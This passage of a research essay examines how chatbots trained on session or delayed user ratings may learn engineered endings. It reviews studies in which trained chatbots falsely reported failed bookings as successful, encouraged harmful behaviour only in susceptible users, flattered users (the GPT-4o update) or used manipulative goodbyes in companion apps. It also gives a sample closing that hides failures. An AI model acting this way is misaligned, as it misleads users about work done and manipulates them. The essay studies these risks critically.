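| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left people slightly worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Before they knew the outcome, people rated it as highly as the other chatbot, so a company that collected only session ratings could not have told the two apart. Among the people advised by the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those early ratings also did not correlate significantly with true utility.

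This is good evidence that training can widen the gap between approval and benefit, although a language model supplied the training feedback and the human test covered only ten scenarios. Hindsight in this study means seeing the outcome, and participants gave their second rating within the same sitting, so the study is not evidence about memory. It measures the benefit of knowing the outcome when giving a delayed rating, without the drawback of forgetting the experience.

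### Training on simulated approval

In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one task, the chatbot tried to book something for a user, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

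In another task, users confided in the chatbot as they would in a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and with so few users affected, they did not differ from the original model's. If a chatbot learned to use engineered endings only with people who respond to them, those endings could also go unnoticed in average figures.

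Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, a subtler fault.

The experiment provides little evidence about endings because its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, leaving no long middle for the chatbot to neglect. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations. They blame their training method, which seems plausible, but it remains unclear whether the behaviour extends to long sessions. The users were also language models following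 the researchers' instructions, so the results show the effects of training on flawed feedback, but not how often real people give such feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

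OpenAI's early assessment is that the new signal from users' clicks, together with the update's changes to memory and its use of fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because these changes were combined, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. It fits the earlier point that a flawed rating can do more damage as its weight among the signals grows.

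Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company's trials measure clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. These largely measure approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably pass.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The episode supports the claim that training on user approval can pull a deployed model away from what is good for its users. But users give a thumbs up or down to a single reply, so the episode does not show whether the last reply of a session improves at the expense of the others.

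### Goodbyes in companion apps

The most direct evidence that chatbots alter endings comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by measuring how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Using a list of 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl", it found farewells in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app. More than half of the longest conversations contained a farewell. A simple word list would therefore be enough to predict the ending in a fair minority of conversations.

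De Freitas and colleagues then tested six companion apps, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, followed by a scripted goodbye, and two researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
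| Flourish | 0% |

The headline rate of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the rate to 31.2 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others were to imply that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or to hint at something the user would miss. These rates are for new users after four exchanges, and they could be higher or lower for someone who has used the app for a year.

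To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for fifteen minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six replies. They were then free to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange in which a user said goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments:

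| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 60 |
| Plea not to leave a chatbot that needs the user | 42 | 70 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 74 |

The neutral farewell was warmer in the first experiment than in the second. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best, and people who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed, but expected enjoyment did not. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave.

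The manipulative goodbyes increased time spent in the app, so they differ from the engineered endings discussed so far, which raise the later rating of a session. The plea and the pretended grab also made people more inclined to quit the app. If people who are more inclined to quit also rate sessions lower, training on session ratings would discourage those two tactics, while training on time spent could encourage all five. The hint is more worrying, because it kept people six times as long as a neutral farewell without making them more inclined to quit. But De Freitas and colleagues did not ask people to rate the whole conversation, and someone who reads a single exchange may react differently from someone who has just had the conversation.

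### Where the endings came from

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish what causes the manipulative goodbyes, but they mention optimization of the models, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) as possibilities. They had expected Flourish to be different because it focuses on mental health and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose. The other five apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, all of which reward longer use.

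The commercial incentive doesn't explain the differences among those five apps, though. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of manipulative replies, while Replika had no advertising and more than twice as many. The manipulation may also come from the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters. A character written as a jealous lover would object to a goodbye even if nobody had trained the model on ratings or time spent.

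General assistants have milder habits of the same kind. In a March 2026 release note, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduces "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The company did not say in the note how the model had acquired this habit or how often it occurred.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models against nine rules for social behaviour. One rule forbids engagement hooks, defined as tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Across all nine rules, the share of failed checks ranged from 13.8 per cent for Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, to 67.3 per cent for Grok-3, released 19 months earlier.

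Those totals aren't rates of hooks, which were not among the three most common failures. They are also higher than the rates in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues chose opening messages that had provoked, or seemed likely to provoke, bad replies. The rates come from a single reply to each opening message, so they don't show whether hooks cluster at the end of a conversation. A separate test on longer conversations doesn't show this either, because it counted a rule as broken if any of the replies broke it. The large drop between the two Grok models does suggest that developers can change this sort of behaviour within a couple of years, whatever caused it.

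The cause is known only in the laboratory studies, where Liang and colleagues and Williams and colleagues trained the chatbots themselves and could compare them before and after training. For the companion apps and OpenAI's teasers, training on user feedback is one of several possible explanations.

### An experiment on endings

The prediction about endings appears to be untested, as a limited search found no experiment that trained a language model on session or delayed ratings and then measured how it ended conversations. The nearest result, *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025), describes a chatbot that recommends products or films and learns from signals such as users' engagement and changes of mood. Its language became more positive overall after training, but this doesn't show that endings changed more than the rest of the conversation.

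A direct test could use unrelated questions, as in the proposed breakdown experiment, and give each user six problems of similar difficulty, one per turn, with a program to check each answer. The researchers would then make several copies of one model and train each copy on a different signal, using the same method, the same amount of data and the same penalty for drifting from the start:

1. The average of ratings that users give after each turn.
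2. A session rating.
3. A delayed rating, collected two weeks later.
4. The rating of the last turn alone.

Training on the last turn alone tests whether the method works. If it doesn't make last turns better than earlier ones, the training is too weak to reveal an effect, and finding no effect of session ratings would be uninformative. This check is necessary because the ten-step training that Williams and colleagues report was unstable.

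After training, new users would work with each copy, and judges who didn't know which copy had written a reply would score every reply from 0 to 10. The main measure would be the ending advantage, the score of the last reply minus the average score of the five before it. Suppose the copy trained on turn ratings scores 7 on every turn and gets 80 per cent of its last answers right. The copy trained on session ratings might then turn out in one of these ways (the figures are invented):

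| Result for the copy trained on session ratings | Turns 1 to 5 | Turn 6 | Ending advantage | Last answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effect on endings | 7 | 7 | 0 | 80% |
| Warmer endings | 6 | 9 | 3 | 80% |
| More careful work on the last problem | 6 | 9 | 3 | 95% |

Warmer endings would confirm the prediction, because a peak-end rating would rise from 7 to 9 even though the average score had fallen from 7 to 6.5 and the last answers were no better. More careful work on the last problem would also favour the ending, but it would benefit users, and the researchers would have to weigh that benefit against the poorer earlier answers.

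To check that the ending causes the higher rating, the researchers could randomly change which copy writes the sixth reply. Some users would get five replies from the copy trained on turn ratings and a last reply from the copy trained on session ratings, and others would get the reverse. If a last reply from the copy trained on session ratings raises session ratings by a full point, whichever copy wrote the first five, then the ending is the cause. If session ratings were a plain average of the six turns, a last reply that was two points better would raise them by only a third of a point.

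A second version of the experiment would stop each session at a random turn that the chatbot couldn't predict. The ending advantage should then disappear. If it remained, something other than the predicted incentive would be causing it. For example, the chatbot might get better or friendlier as a conversation goes on.

Testing would take far fewer sessions than training. If ending advantages vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 2 points, a common rule of thumb gives about 256 sessions per copy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a point. Training one copy on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of sessions, the number that Liang and colleagues used for each task, would take 20,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, that is more than 3,300 hours of people's time, and many users would never answer a request for a rating two weeks later.

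A cheaper first step would be to use simulated users whose session ratings follow the formula from the six-turn example, with a known weight w on peak-end. Researchers could train one copy of the model at w = 0, another at 0.25 and so on, and see whether the ending advantage grows with w. This would test whether training produces the endings that get higher ratings. Measuring how much weight people give to endings would take a separate experiment with real users, such as one that moves a breakdown from early to late in a session.

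## When a better ending is a real benefit

Even if that experiment found that training on session ratings improves endings, it would not show that users are worse off. Calling a rating distorted because it gives the ending extra weight assumes that a session's quality is the sum of its moments, so a good last turn counts only for as long as it lasts. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about that assumption.

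### Was the students' choice a mistake?

The case for judging an experience by its total pain is clearest in the cold-water experiment. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the longer trial as a mistake that the offer of a dry towel would have prevented. In 1997, Kahneman and colleagues considered the likely reasons the students might have had for choosing it. In interviews, the students gave no sign of wanting to endure more pain, and all of them took their hands out as soon as they could. None described the warming water as pleasant. The longer trial didn't feel better afterwards either, because the relief was stronger after the short one.

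Repetition doesn't seem to correct the preference. In a similar experiment by Schreiber and Kahneman, people heard pairs of unpleasant sounds, such as ten seconds at 78 decibels and the same ten seconds followed by four seconds at 66. They tended to choose the longer sound to hear again, and this did not change over ten choices.

The philosopher John Broome thinks it is wrong to add pain to an experience just to give someone the ending they prefer, because pain is bad in itself. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects his explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. She offers other interpretations of the data, each of which introduces a different ethically relevant value. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) supports her with evidence from pain research and agrees that a false memory of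 pain need not make a preference about future pain irrational.

The simplest defence of the students is that they valued gradual relief for its own sake. None of them mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, which is evidence against this explanation. But people often can't say why they chose something, as the choice-blindness experiments found, so the students may have valued gradual relief without mentioning it.

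### Memories that outlast the event

The sum of momentary ratings can include later moments of remembering, which addresses the common objection that an experience lasts for hours and its memory for years. One of the outcomes Kahneman and colleagues propose to measure is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. The momentary ratings from each evening of slides are added to the sum like any others.

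The forty minutes of the tax session add up to −70. No ending could have made the total positive, because thirty of those minutes were at −3, and the other ten would have had to average more than +9 on a scale that stops at +5. But suppose that having the tax return finished leaves the woman one point happier for the rest of the evening than she would otherwise have been. After seventy minutes, the total is back to zero. That relief comes from the working formula, and the apology probably adds little to it.

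The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the colonoscopy trial. If the added period of up to three minutes felt like 1.7 out of 10, the average pain at the close, it added at most about 5 pain-minutes in exchange for a remembered discomfort half a point lower. Suppose that thinking back to the procedure hurts a tenth as much as the remembered rating (an invented figure). The better memory then spares a patient 0.05 points of pain for each minute of thinking about it, so a patient would have to think about it for about 100 minutes to make up for the added pain. Few people probably do, so the case for the gentler ending depends mainly on whether it makes patients more likely to return.

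### Which kind of happiness people want

Another way to test the premise is to ask people what they want. Mogilner and Norton (2018), in *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, did this in five studies with 3,351 people. Participants had to choose between happiness felt from moment to moment and happiness felt when looking back. Some chose for their whole life and others for a shorter period. The table shows the share who chose moment-to-moment happiness:

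| | Whole life | Next hour |
|---|---|---|
| United States (first study) | 79% | 49% |
| England and the Netherlands | 65% | 38% |
| China and Japan | 81% | 84% |

In another study, people choosing for an hour in the last year of their lives split much as Americans did for the next hour, with 54 per cent preferring moment-to-moment happiness. Impatience for the happy memory to begin therefore doesn't explain the American split. Those who preferred moment-to-moment happiness mostly gave living in the present as their reason, while those who preferred remembered happiness said they treasured memories or wanted a happiness that lasts.

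A chatbot session is closer in length to an hour than to a life, so many Western users might say they would rather remember it happily than enjoy it. But the choice was hypothetical, and participants weren't asked whether someone else may improve their memory of an hour without improving the hour. The majority preference for moment-to-moment happiness also doesn't show support for summing it, because the question didn't cover how to add up moments or weigh their length.

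Cojuharenco's guessing experiments can also be relevant here, though they concern what a rating reflects, not how experiences ought to be valued. Her guessers often asked about more than momentary ratings, including the rater's personality and whether the music would suit a romantic dinner. In the music experiment, two-thirds of the guessers combined at least two such kinds of question, and only 22 per cent kept to the momentary ratings. If users treat ratings the same way, a five-star rating for a session may mean "I would use this again" more than "I enjoyed those forty minutes".

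### Lives that get better

A deeper objection is that order can matter even when every moment, including every moment of remembering, has been added up. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares a life that rises from a deprived childhood through early struggles to success and a peaceful retirement with one that declines from a blissful start into a miserable old age. He thinks most people would call the improving life better, even though both contain equal amounts of momentary well-being. He argues only that this judgement is reasonable, whereas an additive view implies that it is false.

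A defender of the sum could reply that people imagine the joys and miseries of adulthood as more intense than those of childhood, so the two lives don't have equal sums. Velleman doubts this, because he thinks people would explain their preference by saying only that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse.

Velleman's view does not support the extra weight that the peak-end rule gives to endings, because he rejects the idea that later goods simply count for more. If a politician knew nothing else about his life, he would probably not care whether his ten successful years came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care whether they followed a long struggle or preceded a collapse. The connection between the struggle and the success also matters. An election victory makes the years of work worthwhile, while a lottery win that lets him retire makes them superfluous, even if both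 leave him equally well off from day to day. A formula that uses only the amounts of well-being and their order, such as the peak-end rule or a recency weight, cannot capture that difference.

In one version of the tax session, the two failed formulas reveal that the spreadsheet stores some amounts as text, which leads to the fix. In another, they reveal nothing, and the chatbot eventually gives a formula it could have given in the first minute. Both versions could have the same momentary ratings, but on Velleman's view, the ending redeems the bad half-hour only in the first. He also holds that later events can't change how well off a person was earlier, so even in the first version the half-hour was just as unpleasant at the time.

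Velleman writes about lives and long stretches of them, and forty minutes with a spreadsheet may be too minor to have much of a story. Some philosophers don't accept his view even for whole lives. A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends adding up the good and subtracting the bad, and counts a life's story only when it affects the person's experience. By that standard, the first version is better only if the woman feels better for knowing that her patience led to something.

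### Prolonging a colonoscopy

The colonoscopy trial is a harder case than the cold-water experiment, because a better memory might lead a patient to have a test that saves her life. In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues anticipated that few patients would consent beforehand to extra pain solely to improve a memory, but that patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one. They weren't sure which of these preferences should count. But Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors.

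In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025), Richard Armitage of the University of Nottingham judges the practice by the usual principles of medical ethics.

Armitage concludes that a gentler ending to a colonoscopy meets doctors' duty to promote their patients' health, because it encourages patients to return for repeat colonoscopies, which can find disease early. He treats the increase in return visits as established, but the trial's raw difference of five percentage points could be due to chance. If the difference is real, doctors would have to prolong twenty procedures to gain one extra returning patient. Armitage also suggests that gentler endings could make patients more willing to have other unpleasant tests, such as cervical screening, but says there is no evidence for this yet.

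Doctors needn't give the clinical reason for every instruction, such as not eating before surgery, but Armitage argues that they should disclose whatever patients are likely to consider significant. Extra pain with no immediate medical benefit surely qualifies. Keeping it secret would be paternalistic, and it wouldn't count as a nudge, because a nudge leaves people free to refuse and patients can't refuse something they don't know about. Telling them might weaken the effect, as knowing about a placebo can. The trial didn't test this, because its patients didn't know which ending they had. Kahneman reports that people still preferred the longer cold-water trial after learning how the two differed, which suggests that some of the effect might remain after disclosure, but those people had already formed their memories.

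A doctor may cause a smaller harm to prevent a greater one, as when a surgeon amputates a gangrenous leg. Armitage doubts that this justifies the longer colonoscopy, because the patient hasn't consented and the benefit is uncertain. Researchers can estimate the average benefit across many patients, but how bad the extra minutes are depends on the patient, and the doctor can't find out without asking.

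The doctrine of double effect permits an act with a foreseen bad effect under four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the doctor must not intend the harm as an end or a means, the good must be unattainable without the harm, and the harm must not be out of proportion to the good. Armitage thinks the first condition probably holds and the fourth is uncertain. He says the second fails because the doctor uses the prolonged pain as a means to a better memory.

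That last claim is open to dispute. The memory improves because the final minutes hurt less than the earlier ones, and painless minutes would presumably work at least as well, so the doctor need not intend the pain. But this also makes the third condition harder to meet, because a doctor who could make the last minutes painless would not need to cause the harm. Armitage adds that other methods also bring patients back, and that relieving the worst pain may improve memory more than improving the end does. The appeal to double effect therefore fails on the third condition even if he is wrong about the second.

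**Justice.** The extra minutes cost a hospital little, and treating disease early is usually cheaper than treating it late. Armitage also expects the groups who now have the fewest tests to benefit most. This seems doubtful, because a gentler ending can't influence people who have never had the procedure.

Armitage objects more to the secrecy than to the added minutes. A doctor could meet most of these objections by explaining the purpose and letting the patient decide, provided the added minutes still had their effect after the explanation. Patients benefit from returning for a colonoscopy because it is a useful test. This argument applies poorly to chatbots, where a user who returns because she misremembers a poor session may get another poor session.

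### Three tests for a closing message

A developer needs a way to tell a useful close from an engineered ending, and the cases above suggest three questions.

The first test is whether the ending would still help if the user forgot how it felt. Mogilner and Norton open with Kahneman's question of whether you would choose the same holiday if you knew you would lose all your photographs and memories of it afterwards. For a chatbot, the test should remove only the impression left by the ending and leave the user her files and the transcript, because a good summary is useful when she has forgotten the details and rereads it. Comfort can also pass the test, because kind words make a grieving user feel better while he reads them, whether or not he remembers them later.

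The second question is whether the ending would still work if the user knew why it was there. Manipulative goodbyes in companion apps would mostly fail this test, since few people would stay for a hint they knew was meant to keep them there. But passing is not enough, because the cold-water preference persisted after an explanation and still meant more pain.

The third question is whether the ending hides an earlier failure. An ending fails if it leaves the user believing something false about the session, or unaware of a problem that could still affect her. The chatbot doesn't have to list every mistake she saw for herself.

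Suppose that the tax session was the version in which the failed formulas led nowhere, and that the chatbot never checked the travel costs. It could close like this:

> The total in F12 now matches your receipts. My first two formulas added the wrong column, so I'd delete any copies you made. I haven't checked the travel costs in rows 40 to 52. Two of them have no date and need one before you enter the total on the form.

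Or it could close like this:

> We did it! That was tricky, and every attempt brought us closer. Your spreadsheet is in great shape, so you can file with confidence. Thank you for your patience!

| | First closing | Second closing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps if she forgets how it felt | Yes, because the corrections stay in the spreadsheet | No, apart from a few pleasant seconds |
| Survives disclosure | Yes, since its purpose is to help her finish the return | Probably not, if she learns that it is there to raise her rating |
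| Hides an earlier failure | No | Yes, because it presents useless attempts as progress and leaves out the unchecked rows |

The second closing would probably get the better rating. If the worst moment of the session felt like −3, the first closing like +1 and the second like +3, the peak-end rule with equal weights predicts a rating of −1 with the first closing and 0 with the second. Training on session ratings would then favour the closing that could lead the woman to file a wrong return.

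The chatbot could add "Thank you for being so patient" to the first closing and still pass all the tests. The benefit would be the few seconds of pleasure the thanks gave her. The thanks might raise her rating by more than that benefit justifies, which is a reason to discount the rating rather than to ban politeness.

The third test matters most when the user hasn't seen the work, as with a programming assistant that shows her only a final summary. If the summary leaves out a failed test, her rating could be an honest and accurate response to everything she saw.

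## Collecting later ratings that are less distorted

A company that collects session or delayed ratings can change when it asks for them, how it words the question, what users see while they answer, and how it trains on the results. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from studies that didn't involve chatbots, including experiments with boxes of household objects and month-long surveys of happiness. Some changes reduce one distortion and make another worse, so a company has to know which one it is trying to reduce.

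### When to ask

*First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) tested the timing of judgements in nine studies with 569 people. Participants opened boxes at an imaginary garage sale and saw a series of objects with their values. Each box held 20 objects, and all the boxes had the same total value, according to Duke Today's *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it* (2024). Most objects were cheap, like an old alarm clock, and a few were worth more, like a nice lamp. The valuable objects came at the beginning, middle or end, or were spread evenly through the box. Participants earned real cash based on the boxes they chose.

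People who judged the boxes soon after opening them preferred those that began with valuable objects, and overestimated the value of those boxes by about 10 per cent. They were also worse at remembering which objects in them were valuable. After a night's delay, people liked the boxes equally wherever the valuable objects were clustered.

The quick judgements favoured strong beginnings, whereas the peak-end rule predicts a preference for strong endings. A session rating might therefore reward a chatbot for a brilliant first reply as well as a warm last one. Waiting a day reduced the effect of position in this experiment. But because every box had the same total, the experiment can't show whether people who waited were better at telling more valuable boxes from less valuable ones.

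Sinclair and colleagues also found that people who evaluated the boxes shortly after opening them kept their preference for early rewards over time. A user who gives a session rating and then a delayed rating may likewise repeat some of the first judgement in the second. To get delayed ratings free of this influence, a company has to ask some users only for the delayed rating.

The evidence on longer delays is weaker. Li and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Geng and colleagues in which peak and end feelings predicted later evaluations well after short delays but less well after long ones. Somewhere between three and seven weeks, people began to rely more on general knowledge about the kind of event. But Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, point out that the study had a small sample, used daily reports instead of momentary ones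 and did not control for the average. The weakening may therefore partly reflect the fading influence of the whole experience, not just of its peak and end.

Put together with the evidence on rosy retrospection, these studies suggest roughly the following trade-off:

| Time of rating | What is likely to distort it | What the user knows about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Strong beginnings and endings | Whether the answer looks right |
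| One day to three weeks later | Forgotten minor faults | Often, whether the answer worked |
| Two months later | Opinion of the product in general | Usually, whether the answer worked |

For a task whose result appears within days, asking for a rating after about a week seems a sensible compromise, though nobody has tested that interval with chatbots. The company will get fewer replies, because many users won't answer a message about a session they have finished.

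Recording the delay before a rating takes almost no effort. Li and colleagues recorded when every consultation ended, and their patients gave ratings a median of 4.1 minutes later and at most 26. They note that field studies of patients usually don't report this delay, so readers can't tell which kind of memory the ratings reflect. A company that mixes ratings given after an hour with ratings given after a month has the same problem.

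### How to word the question

Scharbert and colleagues tested question wording by comparing people's later judgements of their happiness with reports they had given at random moments. Several times a day for four weeks, 1,889 people across four samples reported how happy they were. They then rated their agreement with "In general, I feel happy." In three of the samples, the researchers also randomly assigned each person one of two more specific questions. One was about having felt happy over the past four weeks. The other was about the person's average response to "I feel happy," after a reminder that they had been reporting their feelings regularly.

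The table shows how strongly each later judgement depended on the average of the momentary reports, the single happiest report and the last report. Each weight is the change in the later judgement, in standard deviations, when one of these measures rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

| Question | Average | Happiest report | Last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
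| Over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.10 |
| Average response | 0.67 | 0.01 (could be chance) | 0.04 (could be chance) |

Asking about the average response therefore removed any clear effect of single moments. Fewer people answered this question (374, compared with 1,889 for the general question), but the smaller sample doesn't fully explain the result, because the confidence interval for the happiest report (−0.08 to 0.10) excludes the 0.13 found for the general question. The difference between the two specific questions is less certain, because their intervals for the last report overlap.

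Scharbert and colleagues had no firm prediction about the wording's effect. A precise question might make people think harder and rely less on shortcuts. It might also send them back to particular moments in memory, where peaks and endings stand out. The results for single moments fit the idea that people think harder. But when people estimated their average response, the happiest day and the happiest week still had extra weight (0.15 and 0.21), so the wording only reduced the effect of peaks.

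Asking people to estimate their average response also reduced the exaggeration of bad feelings. With both questions, people remembered more anxiety than they had reported, but the gap was 1.20 standard deviations when they were asked about the past four weeks and 0.67 when they estimated their average response. For stress, the gap fell from 1.13 to 0.46. With both questions, people still overestimated their past happiness by about a third of a standard deviation, so the change in wording doesn't correct the rosy pattern.

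A chatbot company could replace "How was this session?" with "On average, how was this session, from beginning to end?" at no cost, but the benefit might be smaller than in Scharbert's study. Scharbert's participants had some idea of their usual response because they had answered the same question dozens of times, while a user who has given no momentary ratings has to imagine what they would have been.

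Asking users for an "average" also means asking them to leave out length, which builds duration neglect into the instructions. The company can measure how long the task took, or ask users whether the result was worth the time. In the experiment with annoying sounds, people gave length more weight when they also had to judge it.

### Rating moments and episodes

Researchers can avoid most problems of memory by asking people at random moments how they feel, as in the spring-break study, but this is expensive. Participants in Scharbert's four samples averaged between 49 and 93 reports each. The researchers gave some of them €30 and course credit, plus €20 for using an app, and entered others in a raffle for prizes worth €10,000. They still excluded 89 people with fewer than ten valid reports, and 2,192 reports in which someone gave the same answer to every item on the page.

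For some purposes, a single rating at the end of the day is nearly as good as ratings made throughout it. Neubauer et al. (2020), in *How was your day?*, found that end-of-day ratings agreed fairly well with the average of momentary ones and distinguished good days from bad. Ratings of bad feelings gave slightly more weight to the worst and most recent moments. A researcher studying well-being might accept this small bias, but it is riskier in training an AI system, because the system can learn to produce whatever the bias rewards.

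A chatbot could do the equivalent by asking for a rating after randomly chosen turns. If each turn has a one in ten chance of being followed by this question, adding up a session's ratings and multiplying by ten gives the session's total experienced utility, on average. If the scale has a true zero, this would distinguish the ten-turn and forty-turn sessions from the earlier example, whose totals were −8 and −32.

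It can do this only for groups of sessions. With one question every ten turns, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 27 for a single ten-turn session and about 54 for a single forty-turn session. With 1,000 sessions of each length, the errors in the averages shrink to about 0.9 and 1.7, small enough to show clearly that the longer sessions were worse. That would take about 5,000 answers. The calculation assumes that everyone responds, but irritated users may ignore the question or leave before it appears, which would make the sessions look better than they were.

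Random sampling avoids all four distortions because the user rates the present moment and has nothing to remember. But it doesn't stop flattery from raising ratings, as the thumbs-up clicks in OpenAI's April 2025 update suggest. Users also give momentary ratings before they can know whether the answer works.

A company could ask fewer questions by dividing a finished session into episodes, as the Day Reconstruction Method does with a day. The woman with the tax return could rate the opening, the failed attempts and the fix separately, while the company takes the length of each from its records. If she gave +1, −3 and +3, the total would again be −70, from three questions instead of forty.

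The ratings would still come from memory, and her satisfaction with the ending might influence all three. If it raised each by one point, the total would be −30, less than half as bad as it should be but still clearly negative. The method corrects duration neglect and the extra weight of endings better than it corrects rosy retrospection. Some evidence suggests that people weigh episodes sensibly anyway. Li and colleagues describe a study in three countries that used the Day Reconstruction Method. The average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted how they evaluated a day, and endings hardly counted.

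### Showing the session again

Users who can see what happened don't have to remember it. Bewley and Lecue collected judgements from 62 people by showing them looping videos side by side. They had no comparison group that saw each video only once, so their study doesn't show how much the replay reduced the peak-end effect.

Replay let raters see everything, but it didn't solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps made an attempt good. In one task, a simulated agent had to cross a maze to reach food. Most of the recorded attempts that got as far as the top third of the maze also reached the food. People preferred those attempts, but the reward model rewarded the whole top third instead of singling out the important last step. The agent trained on it learned to solve most of the maze and then stop. A chatbot company could ask users to point to the best and worst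 turns, which would help with credit assignment and also show what each user regards as the peak.

Few people will replay or reread a forty-minute conversation, but a timeline beside the rating box would be quicker to take in. It could show one segment per turn, with each segment's length proportional to the time the turn took. The graph experiments on duration neglect suggest drawing every session on the same axis, such as one hour, so that a forty-minute session fills more of the frame than a ten-minute one.

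The company should build the timeline from records such as timestamps, failed tests and repeated requests. If the assistant wrote the recap, training on the resulting ratings could teach it to write flattering recaps, which would themselves become endings designed to raise ratings. Even a list of highlights chosen by the company would influence which moments users treat as the peak.

Letting raters see a record of the experience should reduce rosy retrospection and the misattribution that comes with choice-supportive bias, because both depend partly on what people have forgotten. It should help less with the peak-end rule, because that rule also described how people judged printed discomfort scores.

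### Asking what happened

Questions like "Did you use the formula?" and "Did you have to correct it?" leave less room for feelings than "How satisfied are you?" and are easier to check. A company can sometimes answer them without the user by testing the finished program. The spare day that the man credited to his moving plan was in the plan he rejected. Showing him both plans before he explained his rating would correct the error.

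Asking about the result also gives a delayed rating its main advantage, which Liang and colleagues demonstrated in their shopping experiment. The question needs a "don't know yet" option, because a user who must answer yes or no on the first day will probably guess from how the session felt.

In the survey by Li and colleagues, respondents' general impressions may have influenced every answer. Asking users what happened, and only then asking for an overall rating, might prevent this.

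Luck sometimes decides the result, as when a good moving plan fails because the van breaks down or a bad one succeeds because nothing goes wrong. Like the extra half point on sunny days, luck adds noise but doesn't favour one version of the assistant over another. Factual questions also help little when someone talks to a chatbot for company, because there may be no result to check.

### Teaching people to rate in a certain way

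Developers can also influence the raters instead of changing the reward model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the learning algorithm's assumption about how they choose. Their subjects learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then chose between pairs of short routes.

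The researchers tried to steer people towards judging a route either by the sum of the points along it, which is the usual assumption in training, or by regret, which is how far each move fell short of the best one available. These differ when, for example, a route collects many coins by going the wrong way.

They compared three ways of steering people:

- Displaying the sum or the regret beside each route, without telling people to use it, moved choices towards whichever measure was on the screen. About 40 people took part in each group. This is only a proof of concept, because in real use nobody knows the true points.
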